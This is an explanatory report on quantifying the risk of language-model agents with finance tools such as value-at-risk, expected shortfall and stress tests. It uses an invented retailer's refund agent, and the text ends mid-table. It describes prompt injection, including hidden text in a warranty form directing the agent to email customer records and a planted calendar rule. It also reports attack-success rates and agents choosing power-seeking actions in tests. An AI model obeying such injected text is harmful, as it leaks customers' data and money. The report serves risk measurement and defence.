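# Measuring the Risk of Language Model Agents with the Tools of Quantitative Finance

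## Language model agents and the risk measures used in finance

A language model agent is a language model that can use tools to take actions, such as looking up a record, running a program, sending a message or moving money. Companies now give agents access to customer accounts and payment systems, even though an agent can respond differently to the same request on different runs and some users deliberately try to make it misbehave. Banks and insurers, which have dealt with uncertain losses for much longer, assess them with value-at-risk, expected shortfall, scenario analysis and stress tests. They use the results to decide how much money to hold in reserve and which activities to limit. Whether these measures can serve the same purposes for agents depends on what causes an agent's losses and how much anyone can know about those losses in advance.

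### A customer-service agent

In this invented example, an online retailer uses an agent to run its customer-service chat. The agent handles 20,000 conversations a month. It can read any customer's record, issue refunds of up to $500 without a human's approval, and send email to any address. The agent, together with its instructions, data, permissions, safeguards and users, is one deployment. The same model at another company with other tools would be a different deployment with a different risk.

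Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. Software combines the message with the company's standing instructions and passes them to the model as one text. The model writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text naming a tool and its inputs (here, the record lookup and a customer number). The software runs the lookup and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there until it has issued a refund and written a reply. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes tools that fetch fresh data from tools that act on the world. This distinction matters for losses because an agent that can only look up records might write something embarrassing to the customer, but one that can also send email can disclose those records to a stranger.

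At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the software usually picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. The same refund request can therefore lead the agent to ask the customer for a photograph of the kettle in one run and pay at once in another. Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* that this randomness makes agents fundamentally harder to predict and test than deterministic software. Seeing the agent refuse an improper refund once gives a tester some evidence of how likely it is to refuse, but doesn't show that it will refuse the next one. Losses can also happen without an attacker. Google's security guide *Focus on Agents* gives the example of an agent that accidentally shares private data by emailing the wrong "Mike".

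A user can attack the agent directly, for instance by claiming in the chat to be a store manager with authority to approve the refund, and can reword the claim and try again if it fails. An attacker can also use prompt injection, which is text, often hidden in a document or web page, that the model follows as if it were an instruction. (Some authors call this "indirect" prompt injection and count direct attacks as prompt injection too.) In the retailer's case, white text on a white background in a warranty form might tell the agent to email fifty customer records to an outside address. The customer who uploads the form may be innocent. Prompt injection works because instructions, user messages and retrieved documents all reach the model as text, and the system does not reliably distinguish trusted commands from untrusted content. The harm can also be delayed. Google describes a rule planted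 in a calendar invitation that opens the front door when the user later says some unrelated word.

### From incidents to a loss distribution

Ghosh and colleagues define risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, given the context and the controls in place. Moving from this definition to the risk measures used in finance requires a loss distribution, which gives the probabilities of all possible total losses over a stated period. When losses arrive as separate events, analysts usually build this distribution by combining how often losses occur with how large they are.

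Suppose the retailer has a 90% chance of no serious incidents in a month, a 9% chance of one and a 1% chance of two. Each incident has a 90% chance of being a run of wrong refunds, which costs $2,000, and a 10% chance of being a leak of customer records, which costs $200,000. Suppose also that the cost of each incident doesn't depend on the number or cost of the others. There is good reason to doubt this when attackers are involved, since someone who finds a working trick will use it again. Multiplying out these probabilities gives the full distribution of the monthly loss.

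| Total loss in the month | How it comes about | Probability | Probability of this loss or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | no incident | 90.00% | 90.00% |
| $2,000 | one run of wrong refunds | 8.10% | 98.10% |
| $4,000 | two runs of wrong refunds | 0.81% | 98.91% |
| $200,000 | one leak | 0.90% | 99.81% |
| $202,000 | one of each | 0.18% | 99.99% |
| $400,000 | two leaks | 0.01% | 100.00% |

The average loss is $2,398 a month, nearly all of it from leaks that will not happen in most years. The retailer needs the average for its budget, but to decide how bad a month it should be able to survive, it needs a measure that describes the largest losses in the table.

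Value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss that will not be exceeded with a stated probability over a stated period. For a total loss L and a probability a:

VaR_a(L) = inf{x : P(L ≤ x) ≥ a}

With a = 0.95 the retailer's VaR is $2,000, the smallest amount that covers the month's loss with a probability of at least 95%.

Here "inf" means the smallest such x, which is the loss in the first row of the table where the last column reaches 95%. With a = 0.99, the same procedure gives $200,000. This is a hundred times the VaR at 95%, so a VaR quoted without its probability means very little.

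Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss in the worst stated share of outcomes:

ES_a(L) = (1/(1−a)) ∫_a^1 VaR_u(L) du

With a = 0.95 the retailer's ES is $45,960, the average loss over the worst 5% of months.

The integral averages VaR over every probability level from a up to 1. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, put the difference between the measures as a difference between two questions about the worst 5% of cases: VaR is the least one loses in them, ES is what one loses in them on average. If a leak cost $200 million instead of $200,000, the retailer's 95% VaR would still be $2,000, a defect that did much to recommend ES. (Readers who go to the paper should know that it counts profits as positive and labels the level by the size of the tail, so that 95% here is 5% there. Other authors call ES conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR.)

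The Basel Committee's *Market risk terminology*, part of the international rules for banks, describes ES as the average of all losses exceeding the VaR. This agrees with the formula when the distribution is smooth, but the retailer's losses are concentrated at a few values, and only 1.9% of months, not 5%, have losses above $2,000. Averaging those months alone gives about $117,700, more than twice the correct figure. The definition that Acerbi and Tasche proposed avoids this error by including just enough of the $2,000 months to make up the worst 5%. The difference matters more for agents than for share portfolios because agent losses will often have many zeros and a few typical sizes, so the person doing the calculation should use the formula rather than the verbal description.

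### Scenarios and stress tests

These measures all need probabilities, and for many events nobody has them. Scenario analysis means working out the loss that would follow from a described chain of events. According to the Basel Committee's *Operational risk* (2026), banks typically do this in workshops where managers and specialists trace the causes and consequences of possible events, including rare and severe ones. The retailer's staff might follow a poisoned warranty form from upload to leak, working out which records the agent could open, how long the emails would go unnoticed, and what the lawyers would cost.

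A stress test checks whether a system or firm can withstand severe but plausible conditions. Suppose a retailer's agent can issue refunds, and a phrase that reliably extracts them spreads on social media on a Friday night, with nobody on duty until Monday. The test would check whether the retailer could pay for that weekend's refunds.

A reverse stress test starts from an unacceptable outcome and works back to the events that could cause it. For a bank, the Basel Committee's *Stress testing* (2026) mentions insolvency or a breach of regulatory ratios. For the retailer, the outcome might be $1 million in wrong refunds. At $500 each, that takes 2,000 refunds, a tenth of the month's conversations. One persistent customer could hardly manage that many, but an automated attack could. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a theoretical study by two Federal Reserve authors, Nagaraj and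 Lee (2026) argue that reverse stress tests matter most when the analyst cannot list the dangerous scenarios beforehand, which they consider normal with agents. That seems right for prompt injection, where the possible wordings are practically unlimited but the refund tool can do only a few things.

### Where the measures came from

Value-at-risk (VaR) developed on trading desks. By the 1980s each desk in a large bank had its own measures of exposure, and nobody could add them up because a sensitivity to the oil price and a sensitivity to the yen have no common unit. *History of Value-at-Risk* (Holton, 2002) traces VaR back to stock-exchange rules of 1922, but the version that spread came from JP Morgan. In the late 1980s the bank built a system that modeled its whole portfolio in terms of several hundred market factors, and from 1990 the resulting VaR figures went into a report for its 4:15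 PM Treasury meeting. In July 1993 the Group of 30, a private body of senior financiers, regulators and academics, recommended that derivatives dealers assess their market risk with both VaR and stress tests.

JP Morgan released its method for calculating value at risk (VaR) for free in October 1994, under the name RiskMetrics. *Return to RiskMetrics* (2001) describes the package as a fifty-page technical document with free data on volatility and correlation for roughly twenty markets. Holton notes that it contained no technical breakthrough, but it made VaR widely known. A 1996 amendment to the Basel capital rules, in force from 1998, allowed banks to calculate their capital for market risk from their own VaR models, with a ten-day period and a probability of 99%. The Basel rules for market risk have since replaced VaR with expected shortfall (ES).

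Banks then applied the approach to operational risk, which the Basel Committee's *Definitions and application* defines as the risk of loss from inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems, or from external events. According to the same chapter, the committee has since removed banks' internal models for this risk from the capital rules. Cyber risk came to be treated as a form of operational risk. The committee's guidelines on operational risk place it within information and communication technology risk, alongside legal, conduct and model risks.

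These later applications are much better models for an agent. Data firms such as Reuters and Bloomberg compiled long histories of market prices, which provided the probabilities needed to calculate VaR for market risk. A trading desk also gets a new profit or loss every working day, about 250 a year, to compare with its risk figures. The retailer has no comparable data. On the assumptions above, it has 0.11 serious incidents a month, or one in about 180,000 conversations, so it would wait nine months on average for a serious incident of any kind and seven and a half years for a leak.

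Operational-risk managers are used to such scarce data. Their standard technique, the loss distribution approach, combines frequency and severity as the retailer's table does, but normally uses a severity distribution with a long tail of very large losses. Nagaraj and Lee judge that it fits agent incidents better than the credit-risk models banks use for loan defaults, because harmful actions are rare and severe and have no fixed base rate. They base this judgment on the nature of the events, not on fitted data. Their argument against credit-risk models applies even more strongly to market-risk models, since the records for market risk are better still. Banks also supplement their own loss data by recording near misses and collecting losses from other firms. The retailer could record near misses too, by logging every refund that a supervisor reversed and every email that a filter stopped.

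Cyber risk adds an opponent who adapts to defenses. An attacker who meets a new filter looks for a way around it, whereas an interest rate does not change because a bank has hedged against it. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that past attacks set no upper bound on future ones. Cyber risk most closely resembles an agent's risk in having this adaptive opponent, which also makes both risks very hard to quantify.

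### What a figure has to state

To interpret a VaR of $2,000 for the retailer's agent, a reader needs to know what counts as a loss. Refunds are easy to count. The cost of a leak can include legal claims, fines and notifying customers, but the total depends on which costs are included. The banking definition of operational risk includes legal risk but excludes damage to reputation, so a retailer that followed it would not count the customers it lost over the leak. Nagaraj and Lee argue that there is no defensible exchange rate between an exposed record, a dollar and a breach of compliance rules, so they would keep the harms separate. A company can reasonably decide to count only money, but it then has to say so and handle the remaining harms some other way.

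The period a risk measure covers matters as much. *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (2025) applies VaR and CVaR to the loss from an agent's random outputs in a single run. This is a sensible way to compare designs, but it doesn't give the risk over a month. If a loss exceeds the per-run VaR at 99.99% in one conversation out of 10,000, the retailer should expect two such losses every month. Planted instructions can also lie dormant, so the attack and the loss may fall in different periods. Banks have the same problem with fraud and errors, and typically record the dates when an event occurred, when they discovered it and when they entered it in the accounts.

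Finally, the figure needs data stable enough for past losses to help predict those in the coming period. Even in markets, estimates based on the same good data can differ. Holton reports a 1997 test in which software vendors applied the RiskMetrics method to the same portfolios and data, and their VaR figures for interest-rate swaps had a standard deviation of 21% of the median. Data on an agent have a worse problem because the agent keeps changing. The retailer may replace the model, rewrite the instructions or raise the refund limit, and any of these changes can make last year's incidents a poor guide to next month's. Attackers also learn over time. Test results can stand in for missing losses if the tests resemble real use and someone repeats them after each change. Waiting for actual losses is hardly practical, because a record long enough to contain a single leak would very likely span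 several different models.

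## Estimating how often a model with random outputs fails

The retailer's loss table starts from an invented 90% chance of a month without serious incidents. Replacing that number with an estimate requires running the agent many times and counting its failures. An agent with random outputs can still have a stable failure rate, and statisticians have good methods for estimating one. Covering the range of inputs is harder, because an agent in use receives far more of them than anyone can test, and a few may account for most of the risk.

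### Where the randomness comes from

Each piece of text that the software picks at random is a token, usually a word or part of one. Its probability depends on the scores s that the model gives to all the tokens in its vocabulary:

P(token i) = exp(s_i/T) / Σ_j exp(s_j/T)

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the scores affect the probabilities. Suppose the token that begins a request for a photograph of the kettle scores 2 points higher than the token that begins a refund. At a temperature of 1, the photograph is about 7 times as likely as the refund. At 0.5 it is about 55 times as likely, and at 2 it is less than 3 times as likely. At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the highest-scoring token each time, which is called greedy decoding.

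Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, use a customer-support agent much like the retailer's to show how a single draw can change a run's outcome. A different first action brings back different information, which becomes part of the text for the next step, and the runs diverge. The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, so a tester who fixes its internal state, the model, the text and the details of the arithmetic will get the same output again. But a database row may still change between runs, or a tool may time out, so a tester who wants to study the model's randomness alone has to replay recorded tool results.

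Some variation remains even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces it to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. A customer's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that these small rounding differences can change the chosen token when the two highest scores are nearly equal. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) names the number and type of processors and the precision of the arithmetic as further causes. A forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports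 a test in which 1,000 runs at temperature zero gave 80 different texts.

Engineers can remove this variation too. Thinking Machines Lab wrote replacement routines that give the same result regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 runs then produced identical text. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used system for running models, builds on that work.

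If the retailer switched to greedy decoding with these routines, its tests would become reproducible, which helps when someone has to investigate an incident, but the agent wouldn't necessarily fail less often. Without randomness, and with everything else held fixed, each input fails either every time or never, so the remaining uncertainty is about which inputs the agent will receive. A customer who finds a wording that extracts a refund can then use it repeatedly.

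### What a clean test proves

Let p be the probability that the agent fails in a single run. If the runs are independent, the chance that all n of them go well is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The formula also applies to a month of different conversations if they arrive independently and p is their average failure probability. The retailer's invented figures imply about one serious incident per 180,000 conversations. At 20,000 conversations a month, the chance of at least one incident is about 10% in a month and about 74% in a year.

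When the expected number of failures, np, is small, it is close to the chance of at least one. For larger values the two diverge. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, give the example of a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. It will produce one harmful output a day on average, but the chance of at least one on any given day is only 63%, because some days bring two or three. (Their footnote treats the two quantities as equal.)

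To estimate p, a tester divides the number of failures by the number of runs. If there were no failures, this gives zero, which nobody should believe. A more useful question is how large p could be without making such a clean test surprising. Setting the chance of a clean test to 5% gives

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, meaning that an agent with a higher rate would have passed this test less than one time in twenty. A 1% rate would still mean 200 failures a month for the retailer. Showing that the rate is below one in 180,000 would take 540,000 clean runs, as many conversations as the retailer handles in 27 months.

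Zhang and Kang, in *Certifying LLM Agent Risks in Diverse Scenarios*, set out several more general bounds, which also allow for partial harms and for tests with some failures but need more runs to reach the same upper bound. The simplest, Hoeffding's inequality, adds √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) to the observed failure rate, where δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. With 300 clean runs and δ = 5%, it gives an upper bound of 7.8%, nearly eight times the 1% from the rule of three. Their empirical Bernstein bound takes account of how little the results varied and gives about 4.1%. When each run either fails or doesn't, an exact binomial interval is tighter. Ten failures in 10,000 runs give a 95% interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%, so even a test of that size leaves the rate uncertain by a factor of nearly four.

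### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Developers often test a model's safety by giving it a list of harmful requests and checking one answer to each. Angell and colleagues measured how much this misses. They gave five open models, all with safety training, 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard benchmark, without any of the tricks that attackers use to get around that training. Each model answered each request 10,000 times at a temperature of 1, for a total of more than 15 million answers. A language model judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and answers scoring 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

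| Model | Requests with a harmful answer under greedy decoding | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B is the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples, not the share of answers that were harmful. For many of these requests, the model almost always refused. The table shows that a refusal under greedy decoding is weak evidence that the probability of harm is negligible. Such refusals can also mislead about which model is safer. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 samples per request, it gave them to more.

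The judge is a possible source of error, as Angell and colleagues acknowledge. If it misclassified one refusal in 10,000 as a harmful answer, about 63% of requests would end up in the last column even if the model refused every time. The differences between the models suggest that this isn't the main explanation. Olmo-3-7B scored only 17.9%, so if the judge errs at the same rate on every model's refusals, that rate is at most about 2 in 100,000, and judge errors could account for at most 17.9 of Llama's 74 points. This isn't conclusive, since some models may word their refusals in ways that the judge misclassifies more often.

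The quantity behind these counts is query risk, the probability that a model gives a harmful output to one fixed input, taken over its random outputs:

Q(c) = P(h(x; c) = 1), with x drawn from p(x | c)

Here c is the input, x is an output, p(x | c) is the probability that the model gives that output, and h is the judge's verdict, 1 for harmful and 0 otherwise. Estimating Q by counting harmful outputs is slow when Q is small. If Q is one in 10,000, 10,000 samples contain one harmful output on average, and there is a 37% chance that they contain none. An estimate with a standard error of 10% of Q needs about a million samples for this one input.

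Importance sampling reduces the work by drawing outputs from a different model, q, which produces harmful outputs more often, and then correcting for the substitution:

Q̂(c) = (1/k) Σ_{i=1}^{k} [p(x_i | c) / q(x_i | c)] · h(x_i; c)

Each of the k outputs x_i comes from the substitute. A harmful output is weighted by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the substitute. Suppose, for simplicity, that every harmful output is 2,000 times as likely under the substitute as under the real model, and that 200 of the substitute's 1,000 outputs are harmful. Each harmful output then has a weight of 1/2,000, so the estimate is 200 × (1/2,000) / 1,000, or one in 10,000. This estimate rests on 200 harmful outputs instead of one or two found by chance.

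The estimate is correct on average as long as the substitute can produce every output that the real model can, but a single estimate can still be badly wrong. If the real model can misbehave in a way that the substitute almost never does, most samples will miss that behavior and the estimate will be too low, with no sign of the error in the sample.

In their tests, Angell and colleagues matched the results of brute-force counting with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a query risk of around one in 10,000. They also estimated how often two of the models flattered users or made up facts, using 20 ordinary but leading questions for each fault. The method saved the most samples where the behavior was rarest. But they could check the method only where counting works. Their brute-force estimates used 10,000 samples each, and they left out of the comparison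 any request for which those samples contained no harmful output. For one request to Phi-4, the method gives a query risk of 5 × 10^−12, which is too small for the brute-force results to confirm.

The method as built also requires access to the model's weights, which a developer has but a retailer that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't. The tested models answered single messages without tools or a separate reasoning stage, so they were not agents. Angell and colleagues describe an extension to conversations, which multiplies the probability ratios from each turn and uses a simulator to play the user. Over many turns these products could vary enormously, which would reduce the savings, and the estimate would depend on how realistic the simulated user was.

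### Asking the same question in other words

Query risk applies to one exact wording, and small changes in wording can change it greatly. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests. Phi-4's estimated risk was about one in a million on a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 19% on a paraphrase that asked how such beliefs could be "most potently" spread. That was the worst of 25 paraphrases, so it overstates the effect of a typical rewording, and picking the highest of several noisy estimates exaggerates it further. Still, the differences weren't just noise, because direct sampling on the paraphrases with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner.

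The same thing happens with routine business tasks. In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) asked a small commercial model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to classify a borrower with an income of €60,000, annual debt payments of €24,000 and no missed payments. Under the rules in the prompt, debt payments below 30% of income meant low risk, between 30% and 50% medium, and above 50% high, and missed payments raised the category. This borrower pays 40%, so the risk is medium. The researchers ran five wordings of the question at three temperatures, 100 times for each combination. How often the model wrongly answered "High" depended strongly on the wording, even though the facts and rules stayed the same. Asking the model to review the ratio or calculate it first didn't fix the problem and sometimes made it worse.

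One of the wordings asked for the classification first and an explanation on the next line. In some runs the model began with "High risk", worked out the 40% in its explanation and then corrected itself to medium. This wording was right every time if the scorer reads the whole answer, but not if the scorer reads only the first line. The true failure rate depends on how the answer is used. A loan officer would probably notice the correction, but software that acts on the first line would treat the borrower as high risk.

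The study shows how much a test can miss by using a single prompt or a small sample, but it covers only one model and one borrower, so it can't establish how common such sensitivity is. In a second experiment, the authors asked for the best album ever after telling the model that the user disliked *The Dark Side of the Moon*, its usual choice. At the highest temperature, 50 runs produced seven different albums and 300 runs produced eleven. The model still sometimes named the unwanted album when the dislike came in a separate message, but it never did so in 300 runs when the dislike and the question came in one message. By the rule of three, that result is still compatible with a failure rate as high as 1%.

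Because of this sensitivity, n in the rule of three has to be the number of independently chosen inputs, not the number of runs. Suppose one input in 10,000 makes the retailer's agent fail half the time and all other inputs are harmless, for an average failure rate of 0.005%. A tester collects 1,000 different inputs and runs each of them 100 times. There is a 90% chance that the dangerous input isn't among them, in which case all 100,000 runs will be clean. Setting n = 100,000 would then give an upper bound of 0.003%, which is below the true rate. The correct n is 1,000, which gives a bound of 0.3%. Repeating an input improves the estimate of the risk on that input but gives no information about the inputs the tester didn't collect.

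### Forecasting the riskiest inputs

A developer can't test every input that a deployment will receive, but might be able to extrapolate from the riskiest inputs in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) forecasts failures this way. The method relies on differences in query risk among the test inputs, which exist even when none of them has produced a failure.

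They begin by estimating the query risk p of each test input and converting it into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with the risk, and the double logarithm spreads out probabilities near zero. A risk of one in a million has a score of about −2.6, a risk of 1% about −1.5 and a risk of 50% about 0.4.

Next they rank the inputs by score and work out how rare each score is. The survival function S(ψ) is the share of inputs that score above ψ. With m test inputs, the i-th highest score has an estimated survival of i/(m + 1), so the highest of 1,000 scores stands for about one input in 1,000. They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the survival:

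ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The slope a is negative, since higher scores are rarer. Finally, they extend the line. The highest score among n deployment inputs should be near the level that one input in n exceeds, where S = 1/n. Solving for the score gives

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

and the corresponding risk is p = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

Suppose the retailer tests 1,000 inputs, and the fitted line puts one input in 100 above a query risk of 0.01% and one in 1,000 above 0.1%. Extending the line gives the last three rows of the table.

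| One input in | has a query risk above | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | test |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | test |
| 10,000 | 0.56% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% | forecast |

In five months, or 100,000 conversations, the retailer should expect to see an input on which the agent fails about 2% of the time, even though the agent failed only about 0.1% of the time on the riskiest input in the test.

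Extreme value theory justifies the straight line. This branch of statistics studies the largest values in large samples, which follow one of three patterns under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, for which the logarithm of the survival is close to a straight line at high scores.

They tested the forecasts mainly on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance, and they used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast what would happen with 10,000 or more. For comparison, they also made forecasts with what they call the log-normal method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores. They report errors as average differences in the base-10 logarithm, which the table converts into factors. For example, an error of 1.3 is a factor of about 20.

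| Quantity forecast | Typical error, line through the highest scores | Typical error, log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest query risk among the deployment inputs | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
| Share of inputs whose risk exceeds a set level | factor of 6 to 7 | factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output (from 1,000 test inputs) | factor of 20 | factor of 300 |

Individual forecasts varied considerably around the averages. When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Forecasts that are too low make the risk seem smaller than it is, and this happened in 34% of their forecasts of the highest risk, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

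In most of these tests, "harmful output" meant one specific sentence, whose probability the model can compute in a single pass. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the authors instead sampled full answers and looked for a telltale keyword. Forecasts of the highest risk were typically off by a factor of only about 1.5, probably in part because the highest risks were already large, which left less room for error on this scale. In another test, closer to the retailer's situation, the authors varied the standing instructions that a company might give a model and forecast how likely the model was to choose a power-seeking or otherwise misaligned action in multiple-choice questions. The forecast of the highest probability was off by 5 percentage points on average, or by 14 on questions where no instructions in the test had made the bad choice the more likely one.

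The accuracy needed depends on the decision. A forecast that is typically off by a factor of 20 can still help a developer judge whether a dangerous behavior is likely to appear at all after release. It is much less useful to a retailer deciding how much money to set aside, because an error in the predicted number of failures produces an equally large error in the expected loss. The published method also doesn't include a margin of error.

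### When the line points the wrong way

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies two assumptions that the forecast needs. One is that the tail is log-linear, meaning that the straight line continues out to the size of the deployment. If the riskiest inputs become riskier faster than the line predicts, the forecast will be too low, and if risk levels off, it will be too high. The ten highest test scores can appear to lie on a straight line in either case.

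The other assumption is that the test set is representative, including the kinds of input that will turn out to be riskiest. Suppose one conversation in 5,000 involves a gift card, and the retailer's agent handles gift cards badly. A test set of 1,000 conversations has an 82% chance of containing no gift cards, while a month of 20,000 conversations has a 98% chance of containing at least one. If the test set contains none, the line describes only the risk of conversations without gift cards, though perhaps very accurately. Drawing the line differently would not help, because the test scores contain no information about gift cards.

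To test the forecast on real messages, Schwarzer and Niekum used prompts marked as toxic in the WildChat dataset. They tested eleven open models with between 270 million and 32 billion parameters, and defined the risk as the probability that a model's answer begins with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the forecast was too low for all eleven models at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was furthest off, the actual highest risk was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

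This result is weaker evidence against the forecast than it seems, because the test used only 44 prompts and the authors selected each model's worst deployment size. When they tested one of the models on larger sets with a similar risk score, the forecast was on average too low with 1,000 test prompts, roughly right with 5,000 and too high with 25,000. A user could add a margin to a forecast that was always too low, but an error that can go in either direction is harder to correct.

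Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead of the forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small part that represents the test and a large part that represents deployment, forecast the results on the large part from those on the small part, and adjust the model to reduce the error. In a game where a language model must keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 on passwords not used in training, meaning that the typical error in the highest leak probability fell from a factor of more than 50 to about 2. In a simple grid world, where an agent must reach a goal without stepping into traps, the squared error fell by a factor of 14, although ordinary training for better performance did about as well there.

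A model can become more predictable by failing more often. In one run without safeguards, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5. The main method therefore blocks the training signal for any score that the signal would push up. With this restriction, the highest risks also fell sharply.

The gains on real prompts were smaller. The first attempts at training on the toxic prompts left the models answering ordinary questions mostly with asterisks. A gentler version, designed to change the model as little as possible, cut the squared error on these prompts by a factor of 3.2, which reduces the typical error by a little under half on a logarithmic scale. The method is promising for developers, who can train a model and have the resources to score deployment-sized sets of inputs during training. The retailer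 could benefit only if its supplier had done this work, and only for the kinds of failure the supplier had chosen to score.

### Whether test inputs resemble real ones

All these methods assume that the test inputs resemble the inputs the model will receive in deployment. The rule of three relies on this assumption when someone applies its bound to future conversations. Importance sampling estimates risk only for inputs the tester already has. Jones and colleagues explicitly assume that their test and deployment inputs come from the same distribution, and Zhang and Kang note that statistical guarantees like theirs can fail when the distribution shifts.

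The forecasts work well when the test inputs closely resemble the deployment inputs. Angell and colleagues randomly assigned 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases to testing and 70% to stand for deployment, and accurately predicted the chance that the riskiest deployment input would exceed a given risk. Both parts contained paraphrases of the same requests, so the test was about as representative as possible. In the password game, Schwarzer and Niekum instead took the test prompts only from the mildest family of attempts to extract the password and the deployment prompts from the other families. The squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83, so the typical error grew from a factor of more than 50 to a factor of about 5,000.

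A general comparison of test and deployment inputs may not reveal such a problem. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of inputs can have nearly identical distributions of risk scores by common statistical measures, yet differ by any amount in the highest score expected in a large enough deployment. A very small share of unusual inputs is enough to cause this difference, and it barely affects a comparison of the full sets.

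They also derive a partial remedy. If the retailer assumes that inputs above any high level of risk are at most ten times as common in use as in the test, it can make the forecast for ten times as many inputs. In the invented example, this would raise the highest risk to expect in 100,000 conversations from 2.1% to 5.4%. The forecast could still be wrong, because the line may be wrong and the factor of ten is a judgment that can't be derived from the test data.

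The best source of realistic inputs is the deployment itself. Jones and colleagues suggest using past queries or a small trial with real users, and the retailer could draw its test inputs from last month's chats. These will represent next month's chats reasonably well if customers keep asking similar questions. They won't cover the questions that follow a product recall or a new returns policy, and they are least useful against an attacker, who chooses inputs to make the agent fail.

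## What deliberate attackers do to the estimate

An attacker looks for wording that makes the agent fail, which an ordinary customer doesn't do. Take the invented agent that fails half the time on one input in 10,000 and never on any other. In a month of 20,000 ordinary conversations, the dangerous input comes up about twice and causes about one wrong refund. An attacker who has found that input can use it in 2,000 conversations and expect 1,000 wrong refunds, or $500,000 at the $500 limit. A test on ordinary inputs would still give a failure rate of 0.005%, because the agent hasn't changed.

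Someone who tried ordinary phrasings at random would need 20,000 attempts on average to find one that works, and the retailer would probably notice. An adaptive attacker, who adjusts each attempt based on the system's last response, can expect to need far fewer. The attacker can also search on another company's deployment of the same model, where the retailer can't see the attempts, or copy a wording that someone else has posted online.

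The probability of a loss therefore depends on how many attempts the attacker can make and how much a success is worth. It also depends on the retailer's defenses, because they affect which attacks are worth trying.

### How success grows with the number of attempts

Most of the published measurements come from system cards, the documents in which developers describe their tests of a new model. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports results on a prompt injection benchmark built with the security firm Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes for AI security. The benchmark had 28 scenarios in which an agent writes code, uses tools or operates a computer through its graphical interface. Its 1,130 attacks were meant to make the agent do something irreversible, such as leaking private data or making an unintended payment. They were written by people in public competitions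 and selected because they worked on several models.

A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. (These are Anthropic's figures for a competitor's model, and the models of other companies may have had additional safeguards switched on.)

If every attempt had the same chance p of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^k, as in the earlier formula for repeated runs. The table compares this formula with published results. Some of these are for Claude Opus 4.5 and come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 come from Anthropic's card for that model, and those on an enlarged, 37-scenario version of the benchmark come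 from Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1.

| Model and test | Success in one attempt | Attempts allowed | Published success | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |
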